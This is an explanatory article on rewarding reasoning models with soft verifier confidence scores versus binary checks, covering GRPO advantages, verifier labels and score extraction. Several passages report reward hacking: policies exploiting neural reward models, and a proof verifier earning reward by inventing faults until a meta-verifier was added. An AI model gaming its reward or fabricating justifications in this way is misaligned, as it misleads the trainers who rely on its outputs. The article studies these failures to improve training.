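# Verifier confidence scores as rewards for reasoning models, compared with pass-or-fail checking

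## Background: how reasoning models are rewarded

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers first train it to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In most published work on mathematics and programming, the reward is binary, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It can also be soft, meaning any value between 0 and 1. A soft reward is often a second language model's confidence that the attempt is right.

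### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. At each training step, it writes several solutions to each problem in a new batch, with enough randomness in the sampling that the solutions differ. Each solution is a reasoning trace, a series of written steps that ends in a final answer. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, assigns each trace a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward traces more probable and low-reward traces less probable.

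*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the models from the company DeepSeek that made this recipe popular. For the first of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the policy wrote 16 traces for each of 32 questions at every training step, or 512 traces in all. Each trace could be up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) long, and this limit doubled later in the run. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The policy saw no worked solutions in this run. It received rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags.

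An outcome reward is a single number for the whole trace, given at the end. It doesn't indicate which of several thousand tokens helped, so good and bad steps in the same trace get the same credit. Process reward models avoid this by scoring each step, but they require a judgement on each one.

### From a reward to an update

A reward of 1 on a problem that the policy always solves is no reason to change anything. The same reward on a problem it nearly always fails is worth a lot. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each trace with the other traces for the same problem. For a group of G traces with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trace i is

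$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the trace more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. With an outcome reward, every token in the trace gets the same advantage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division:

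$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

If the policy writes three answers to a problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. If these are also divided by the standard deviation, 0.47, they become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The division scales all three advantages by the same factor, so their signs and proportions stay the same.

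That size matters when a batch contains many problems, because the standard deviation differs between groups. In a group of eight traces with four right and four wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. With seven right and one wrong, it is 0.33, so the division triples them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, since very easy and very hard questions gain weight relative to the rest. Before the division, the average size of an advantage is 0.22 in the seven-to-one group and 0.5 in the evenly split group. After it, the averages are 0.66 and 1.0, so the division narrows the relative gap without reversing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the formula as loudest on prompts that are almost decided, although the lone wrong trace in the seven-to-one group does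 get a very large push (−2.65).

Liu and colleagues found another bias in GRPO, in how it averages over tokens. GRPO divides each trace's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer. Dr. GRPO removes that division too.

Under either formula, if all traces in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With binary rewards, this happens whenever the policy solves the problem in all of the traces or in none of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

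### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier uses rules to check the model's answer against an answer key, the list of reference answers to the training problems. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a typical version. A program takes the contents of the last box in the model's answer and compares them with the reference using math-verify, a library that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

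For programming problems, the verifier runs the code. The same system runs each submitted program in an isolated environment against the problem's tests and gives it 1 only if it passes all of them. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0, the same as one that does not run at all. Gupta and Joshi also include formal proof checkers such as Lean in this family.

The remaining option is to use a language model as the verifier, which trainers tend to do when the other methods cannot grade the answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a training setup in which the verifier depends on the dataset. Exact string matching grades one set of trivia-style questions, math-verify grades the mathematics, and test cases grade the code. For general knowledge, science and medicine, a small language model reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer,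 and replies yes or no. The researchers did not show this judge the policy's reasoning, to avoid biasing it.

A model verifier that is given the reference answer has to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Without the reference, it has to judge whether the solution is correct, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, consider as hard as finding the first mistake in it. In the published version, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of two large models with those of human annotators on 500 answers. Given the reference, each model agreed with the humans about 93% of the time. The reference answers were short, around four words, so the figure may not hold for long ones.

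Large developers use both kinds. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rule-based rewards, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores responses against a reference answer, and a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, for requests that have no reference answer. A mathematical proof has no final answer to check, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to judge proofs and used its judgments to reward a proof-writing model. The resulting system achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

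All of these verifiers make mistakes. They can accept a wrong trace, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. A crude string comparison produces a false negative if the answer key has 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5. If a programming problem has too few tests, a faulty program can pass them all, producing a false positive. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as a mistake depends on what the trainer wants from the policy. Accepting a right answer reached by bad reasoning is a false positive only if the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

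Which of the two errors is more common depends on the verifier. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, found that rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and do so more often as the policy gets stronger. Model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. Such exploitation, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, is called reward hacking.

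### How rule-based rewards took over, and where they ran out

Researchers used model verifiers to choose among answers before they used them in this training loop. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. On grade-school word problems, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, which happened even though the first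 model was not trained against the verifier.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier to judge individual steps instead of whole solutions. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the verifier learned to predict those marks. Its score for a solution was the product of its probabilities that each step was correct. Selecting among many solutions with this score solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. On questions from recent American school examinations, selecting among 100 solutions with this score solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Here too, the verifier was used only to select solutions, and the OpenAI group chose not to use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them.

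*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) describes the wider change that followed, from picking the best trace at test time to training on both good and bad traces. The first version of GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, was part of this change. It used a trained reward model to score 64 traces per question, so a trace could be rated somewhat good or very bad rather than just pass or fail. The paper reports that this beat a simpler method that reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored wrong ones. That comparison is weak evidence for graded scores, because GRPO also penalised wrong answers.

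DeepSeek then moved toward rule-based rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever a problem allowed them, because they resist manipulation, and a reward model to check whether free-form answers matched the expected ones. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company dropped neural reward models altogether, because policies learned to hack them in large-scale training and because retraining them took a lot of computing power and complicated the process. For general requests, which rules could not score, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of training, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. The success of these models made binary, rule-based rewards the usual choice for open reasoning models.

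The approach is limited more by the problems than by the algorithm. Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of real mathematics examination questions had a single numerical term as the answer, which a rule can check. For questions drawn from many subjects, the share was 45.4%. These shares depend on the collection, and the reference answers in their school mathematics test averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in the standard test sets. But a trainer who wants to go beyond the standard sets will meet questions like these.

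Su and colleagues also increased the amount of this material used for training from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. On a multi-subject test, the score of the policy trained with rules fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the score of the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. Both policies received binary rewards, so these results are evidence for model verifiers but don't test soft scores. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from training runs with each kind of verifier: a strong model verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

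### Keeping or discarding the verifier's doubt

When a language model does the checking, it assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" before it outputs either one. The trainer can use only the verdict, as a binary reward, or use the probability as a soft reward. Rule-based checking doesn't offer this choice. The two rewards are often nearly the same. When Su and colleagues examined 3,000 soft rewards from training on mathematics, about nine in ten were below 0.1 or at least 0.9, so the choice mostly affects the traces that score in between.

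A model verifier might score the three answers from earlier, which a rule-based check marked 1, 0 and 0, at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these scores give advantages of +0.37, +0.07 and −0.43. If the trainer first rounds the scores to 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. If the second answer is correct and the rule rejected it only because of its notation, rounding rewards it properly, while the unrounded score gives it a fifth of that advantage. If the answer is wrong, the unrounded score still reinforces a mistake, but a fifth as strongly as the rounded score does. Whether keeping the verifier's uncertainty in the reward helps training more than it hurts depends on how often answers that score 0.6 are correct.

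## Deciding what the score should stand for

Asking how often answers that score 0.6 are correct assumes that the score estimates correctness, but many verifier scores between 0 and 1 estimate something else, and some aren't estimates at all. A trainer has to decide early what the score should stand for, because that determines which labels the verifier needs and what the policy will learn to do to raise its reward.

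### Six meanings of 0.7

A score of 0.7 for a trace could be:

- the probability that the final answer is correct
- the probability that the final answer matches a given reference answer
- the probability that every step is valid
- the share of a list of requirements that the trace meets, such as seven out of ten
- the probability that a model will finish correctly from a partial solution
- the probability that a judge will prefer this trace to some other trace

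Whether the answer is correct, whether it matches the reference and whether every step is valid are yes-or-no facts. They are settled as soon as the policy has written the trace, even if nobody has checked, so a score for any of them is a degree of belief. Finishing correctly and winning a comparison are also yes-or-no events, but they haven't happened yet, and their probability depends on which model continues the solution or which judge compares the traces. The share of requirements met is a degree of quality. If a trace meets seven of ten requirements, 0.7 is the correct score and doesn't express any uncertainty.

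Calibration has a clear meaning only when the score is a probability. A verifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the traces it scores 0.7 have the predicted outcome, which must be something people can check. A score that gives the share of requirements a trace meets doesn't predict an outcome in this way, but a trainer can still measure how far it is from an expert's score. One trace is enough to show that such a score is wrong, whereas one wrong answer doesn't refute a probability of 0.7, because about 30% of answers with that score should be wrong.

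The appearance of a rating scale does not reliably show whether a score expresses confidence that an answer is correct or measures how much of the work is right. The mathematics grading prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) asks a model for a rating from 1 to 10, much like a school mark. The rating expresses a belief about the final answer, because the prompt defines 10 as certainly correct and 5 as uncertain, and forbids credit for method. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) asks for marks from 0 to 7 on a proof, using a marking scheme with checkpoints and deductions, so 5 out of 7 describes a mostly complete proof. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, both kinds of rating could be near 0.7 despite their different meanings.

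Even a score with no stated meaning has a success rate attached to it. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, write this rate as

$$h(r) = \Pr(V = 1 \mid R = r)$$

where R is the score from a cheap reward model and V is 1 if the candidate passes the real check. Their search method doesn't need to know h. It checks the highest-scoring candidates first, and assumes only that a higher score never makes passing less likely. That is enough for choosing among candidates, but a soft reward needs more, because the distances between scores set the advantages. If the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 became 0.99, 0.98 and 0.1, the ranking would stay the same, but the middle trace's undivided advantage would rise from +0.07 to +0.29.

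### A lucky trace and a slip

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of trace in which the final answer is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is correct. In one, the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. In the other, the derivation is correct but the model miscopies the result or rounds it incorrectly at the end. Both can happen on a problem as easy as finding how much fence goes around a rectangular garden measuring 3 metres by 6 metres, where the correct answer is 18 metres.

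- Lucky trace: (1) The fence is the length times the width. (2) 3 × 6 = 18. (3) The answer is 18.
- Slipped trace: (1) The fence is twice the sum of the length and the width. (2) 3 + 6 = 9, and 2 × 9 = 18. (3) The answer is 16.

The lucky trace uses the formula for area, which happens to give the same number. The scores below are plausible for a competent verifier. The four requirements are the right formula, correct arithmetic, a last line that agrees with the working, and the right answer.

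| What the score stands for | Kind of number | Lucky trace | Slipped trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | Belief | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| The final answer matches the reference, 18 | Belief | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Every step is valid | Belief | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Share of the four requirements met | Quality | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A model finishes correctly from the end of step 2 | Chance of a future event | 0.97 | 0.97 |
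| A judge prefers this trace to the other | Chance of a future event | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Suppose a group contains only these two traces. If the score is the verifier's confidence that the final answer is correct, Dr. GRPO gives the lucky trace an advantage of +0.465, which teaches the policy to compute perimeters by multiplying. If the score is its confidence that every step is valid, both advantages are close to zero, because both traces contain an error. If the trainer doesn't count the last line as a step, the slipped trace's score for valid steps rises to about 0.97, far above the lucky trace's.

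Other scores in the table depend on details outside the trace. If the answer key mistakenly lists 16, the two scores for matching the reference swap places. A judge who cares more about method than the answer would reverse the preference. A model that continues from the lucky trace's first step will probably multiply and get 18, so the bad step looks promising. On a 4 by 6 metre garden, the same mistake gives 24 instead of 20, so the chance of finishing correctly falls unless the model notices the error.

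### How labels fix the meaning

A trained verifier learns to predict what its labels record, even if its developers call the output something else. Under final-answer labels, like those of Cobbe and colleagues, a trace that reaches the right answer by luck is a positive example. These labels record whether the final answer matches the answer key, so the verifier also learns any mistakes in the key.

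Training a verifier on human step labels makes its score reflect the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop at the first incorrect step to simplify the comparison with final-answer labels. Both kinds of label then carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels also show where the first mistake is.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and bases one on two rules. If every step is correct, the final answer is correct, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. It follows that a step counts as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition is convenient for proofs about verifiers, but it excludes the possibility of reaching a correct answer through an incorrect step. The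 lucky trace reaches 18, so its area formula would have to count as a correct step.

Rollout labels replace the human labeller with sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced the version that most later work builds on. To label a step, a model writes N continuations from that point, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. Let c₁ to c_N be 1 for continuations that reach the reference answer and 0 for the rest. The soft label is the success rate, and the hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeded:

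$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k c_k$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The labels in *Math-Shepherd* agreed with human labels 86% of the time with four continuations per step.

Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. That chance also depends on the model, since a strong one can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good one. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore uses one set of labels for whether the current step is correct and another for the chance of reaching the right answer from it.

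The choice of training labels makes a large difference to what a verifier can detect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested several process reward models on solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. Two of the verifiers started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels located the mistake in 38.2% of cases. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels located it in 3.8%, although it had more training examples (about 440,000 against 264,000). These figures are averages over four sets of problems, one of which has only seven cases, but the verifier trained on human labels was far ahead on all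 four.

### Soft labels against hard labels

The argument for soft labels is that they keep information. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a process reward model on about 200,000 traces with the success rate itself as the target probability, on the grounds that uncertain labels near 0.5 should influence training less. This is roughly right, because with the usual cross-entropy loss, a label's effect on the verifier's prediction is proportional to the gap between the two. The largest possible effect of a 0.5 label is therefore half that of a label of 0 or 1.

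Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels directly. For their first attempt, they took about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. They then tested the verifiers by having them pick one of eight solutions on seven mathematics benchmarks. The verifier trained on hard labels averaged 65.5% and the one trained on soft labels 64.4%. Neither beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. On ProcessBench, both verifiers scored 40.2 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, while a verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5.

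In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues built 3 million examples from rollouts. They then used a language model to check each solution step by step, and kept only the 1.5 million examples where the model and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error. Soft and hard labels did about equally well before this filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests afterward. The researchers think noise had hidden the difference.

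They give two reasons why soft labels did worse. Many valid steps get a label below 1 because the problem is hard and some continuations fail later, which makes good steps harder to distinguish from bad ones. Eight continuations also give only a crude estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 0.18 when the true rate is 0.5. They also tried every cut-off for a positive label from one success in eight to seven in eight. Results got worse as the cut-off rose, so they recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

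This is good evidence against using a success rate as a stand-in for the validity of a step, but much weaker evidence against soft rewards. A verifier trained on hard labels still outputs a probability between 0 and 1, which a trainer can use as a soft reward. The soft labels in this experiment were also accurate about the chance of finishing correctly, which ProcessBench doesn't test. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider estimates of future success well suited to a search method that has to decide which partial solution to extend.

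### From step scores to one number

To get an outcome reward from a process reward model, a trainer has to combine its step scores. Suppose that the scores for four steps are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. The common ways of combining them give quite different results:

| Rule | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.49 | The chance that every step is valid |
| Minimum | 0.60 | The validity of the weakest step |
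| Last step | 0.95 | For a verifier trained on rollouts, the chance that the answer is right |
| Average | 0.85 | Roughly, the share of valid steps |

The product is the natural choice if each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole trace is valid, without assuming that errors are independent. Labels that stop at the first mistake fit this reading, because the verifier trains only on steps whose predecessors were all correct. But the product shrinks as steps are added, even when each score is high. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.13 for forty. Used as a reward, this pushes the policy to write fewer, longer steps, whether or not the reasoning improves. Using the minimum score avoids that problem but can give a trace with five doubtful steps the same reward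 as a trace with one.

Multiplying rollout scores makes no sense. Suppose a policy's chance of solving a hard problem is 0.3 after the first step, 0.5 after the second, 0.9 after the third and 1.0 at the end. The product is 0.135, even though the trace certainly has the right answer. Each score already reflects the earlier steps, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last one. They report that this worked better for verifiers trained on rollouts, but worse for those trained on human or model judgements of steps.

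Their detailed results are more mixed. Four of the reward models use *Math-Shepherd*'s data or its labelling method. Scoring by the last step was the best rule for only one of them when choosing among a 7-billion-parameter policy's solutions, and for none with a 72-billion-parameter policy. The gaps were mostly a point or two. So the argument from meaning is sound, but the choice of rule probably matters less than the choice of labels, at least for selecting among eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues also found that for four of the reward models they examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. For those models, the product and the minimum largely score the final answer, though they are meant to measure the steps.

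Averaging step scores produces a score that measures degree of quality. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that averaging gives credit for valid steps inside a broken argument and narrows the gaps between models, with the weakest model in its ranking scoring 77% as high as the best. *PRISM* (2026) limits this by combining the average with a verdict on the final answer. Its verifier marks each earlier step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the share of correct steps (with neutral ones counting half) sets the score within a range. The range lies below 0.3 if the verifier rejects the final answer and starts at 0.5 if it accepts it. The slipped trace would land in the lower range despite its good working, and the lucky trace would land in the upper one. Such a score is useful for ranking, but 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of being correct, since it is the lowest score an accepted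 answer can get.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

The difference between a correct answer and valid steps matters more if models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models looked for defects in nemotron-3-super's solutions to the 2026 AIME problems. Of these solutions, 80% had the right answer. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in solutions with a right answer, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument, and 4.86 in solutions with a wrong answer, of which 2.31 were fatal. A right answer is therefore decent evidence of sound reasoning, but far from proof. The evidence is weaker when guessing is easy. *DPrivBench* (2026), which uses yes-or-no questions about differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, finds that final-answer accuracy can overstate the quality of a model's proofs,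 especially for weaker models.

These are measurements of finished models. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on each of 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection, using a rule-based reward for the answer only. They measured two properties of the traces before and after training.

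Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. With T tokens in the full trace, the measure is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions (here, between giving the original answer and not giving it). If the model would give the same answer without the trace, the result is close to zero.

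Sufficiency measures whether the trace makes sense on its own. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to write. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, training without reasoning did about as well as training with it, scoring 5 percentage points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points ahead. Both measures rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

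Both problems were fixable. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, with the answers left out, before the usual training. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both and left accuracy about the same.

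Neither measure checks whether the steps are true. Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure, and the lucky trace could score well on it because "3 × 6" is enough to recover 18 without the question. They show that binary outcome rewards can leave the reasoning unused or unreadable, which is a different fault from an invalid step.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked reasoning steps in chess, where a program can verify most claims about a position. They taught Qwen3-8B to write its analysis in a fixed format, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the format and the choice of move. The share of positions where it found the best move rose from 21% to 53%. But the average error in its claims about each side's winning chances grew from 0.31 to 0.45, and the share of traces in which it recommended the move it had rated highest fell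 from 96% to 72%.

In another run, adding a reward for the intermediate claims left accuracy at 54%, lowered the error to 0.22 and raised consistency to 98%. This reward is the weighted share of requirements that a trace meets. The weights shift during training toward the kinds of claim the policy most often gets wrong, so the same trace can earn 0.7 early in the run and 0.5 later. That change is reasonable if the reward measures a degree of quality, but would make no sense if it were a probability.

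### A graded reward for proofs

Proofs are the clearest case for grading quality, because a proof with a small gap is worth more than a proof of nothing. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The verifier then learned to write an analysis of a proof and end it with one of these grades. Its own reward was

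$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s′ is its grade and s is the expert's. A grade that is half a point off earns 0.5.

Although the grades describe quality, under this formula the verifier's score can also reflect how certain it is. Suppose a verifier can't follow a proof and estimates a 40% chance that the expert gave it 0, a 20% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1. Answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while answering either 0 or 1 earns 0.5. The verifier therefore does best by answering 0.5, even though it considers that grade the least likely. As a result, a score of 0.5 can mean either that the proof has minor errors or that the verifier can't tell how good it is.

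DeepSeek found a different weakness in the formula. The verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and making up the faults. The company trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to score whether the faults in an analysis were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate.

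The policy that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of perfection gets nothing. An accurately assessed proof with minor errors gets 0.62. DeepSeek published no run with plain pass-or-fail grades, so the model's competition results can't show how much the middle grade helped.

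When the finished system searched for proofs of the hardest problems, it ran 64 analyses of each candidate and ranked the candidates by their average grade. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the analyses gave 1 and half gave 0.5, which suggests a small flaw, or that three quarters gave 1 and the rest gave 0, which suggests a possible fatal one. The search stopped early only for a proof that passed all 64 analyses, a result without this ambiguity.

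## Reading a score out of a verifier

A language model has no single stored confidence value, so a trainer has to choose where to get the verifier's score. The model turns the problem and the trace into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and then turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. The trainer can take the score from the hidden state, from those probabilities, or from text the model then writes. The same model can score the same trace quite differently depending on this choice.

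### A head that outputs one number

A scalar head is a small extra layer that reduces the hidden state to one number. If h is the hidden state at the end of the trace and u holds the head's learned weights, the score is

$$s = \sigma(u \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the score can take any value in that range. Developers train the head on correct and incorrect traces, usually together with the model beneath it. To score a trace, the model reads the problem and the trace in one pass, without generating any text.

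The weakness is that the model has to reach its judgement in that one pass. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from a set of grade-school word problems. A man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The trace has the pair at $8 instead of $16, so its answer for his savings is $42 instead of $34. A verifier with a scalar head gave the trace a score of 0.999. Another verifier, which wrote out a check of each step before answering, gave it 0.0015 on average.

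### Scores learned from preferences

Many reward models have the same kind of head but learn from comparisons, in which an annotator has picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

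Here r is the head's output before any sigmoid, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 3 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't fix the level of the scores, and a trace that scores 2 on one problem isn't necessarily more likely to be right than a trace that scores 1 on another.

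Passing such scores through a sigmoid gives numbers that look like probabilities but depend on this arbitrary level. Two traces with raw scores of 0 and 1 become 0.50 and 0.73. If the model scores every trace on that problem 3 points higher, they become 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.03, and the advantages in Dr. GRPO shrink with it. Raw scores avoid this because subtracting the group's average removes the constant, but they have no upper or lower limit. Sigmoid outputs can also be far from the true success rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) found that the sigmoid of one widely trained preference model's score was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

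A preference-trained model can also do without a head. Its score is then

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which compares the probability of the whole response under the trained model π with its probability under the original model π_ref, scaled by a constant β. Razin and colleagues trained both versions from the same six language models and found that this one relies more on the exact words of a response. It ranked responses less accurately after paraphrasing or translation, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

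### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the head with an ordinary question. They put "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the trace and took the model's probability of answering "Yes":

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

where x is the problem, y is the trace and I is the question. They trained the verifier by standard next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the next token after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. This costs the same as a scalar head, and because the score is a normal token probability, a trainer can also read it from a model that nobody has trained as a verifier.

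Reading a score from token probabilities depends on the judgement appearing in the token where the trainer looks for it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the uncertainty of a judge with four possible verdicts by making it answer with a single letter. It reports that the most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, while each of the other three letters had a probability below one in 20 billion. A score computed from the letters would have been 1 to many decimal places, even for a close decision. Sometimes the letter wasn't the first token. Many commercial models also don't provide token probabilities, as Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) point out in *VERDI*.

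The wording of the options also affects what the score measures. In a prompt from *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a model sees part of a trace and is told to answer "A" if it is confident that the trace will lead to a correct answer, or "B" if the reasoning is flawed, incomplete or likely to fail. A sound but unfinished trace could fit either letter, so the probability of "A" is not quite the probability of success.

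### A verifier that sees only the last line

The 7-billion-parameter verifier that Su and colleagues used for their soft rewards is a variant of this method. It answers 1 or 0 instead of "Yes" or "No". In the published version, Su and colleagues divide by the total probability of the two permitted answers:

$$s = \frac{p(1)}{p(0) + p(1)}$$

If the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.54, 0 a probability of 0.36 and all other tokens the remaining 0.10, the score is 0.60. In the first version, Su and colleagues sampled a verdict and used p(1) if it was 1, or 1 − p(0) if it was 0. With these probabilities, a verdict of 1 would have given a reward of 0.54 and a verdict of 0 a reward of 0.64, so a rejected trace could get a higher reward than an accepted one. The two formulas agree when the verifier puts almost all of its probability on 0 and 1.

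The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 40,000 questions and sampled four answers to each during training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting 160,000 judgements to make the verifier. Because the answers came from a policy still in training, they varied in quality and were often messily formatted, which the researchers expected to make the verifier more robust. The paper's first version describes the questions as half school mathematics and half multi-subject examination questions, while the published version describes them all as multi-subject. The researchers did not use these questions in later experiments.

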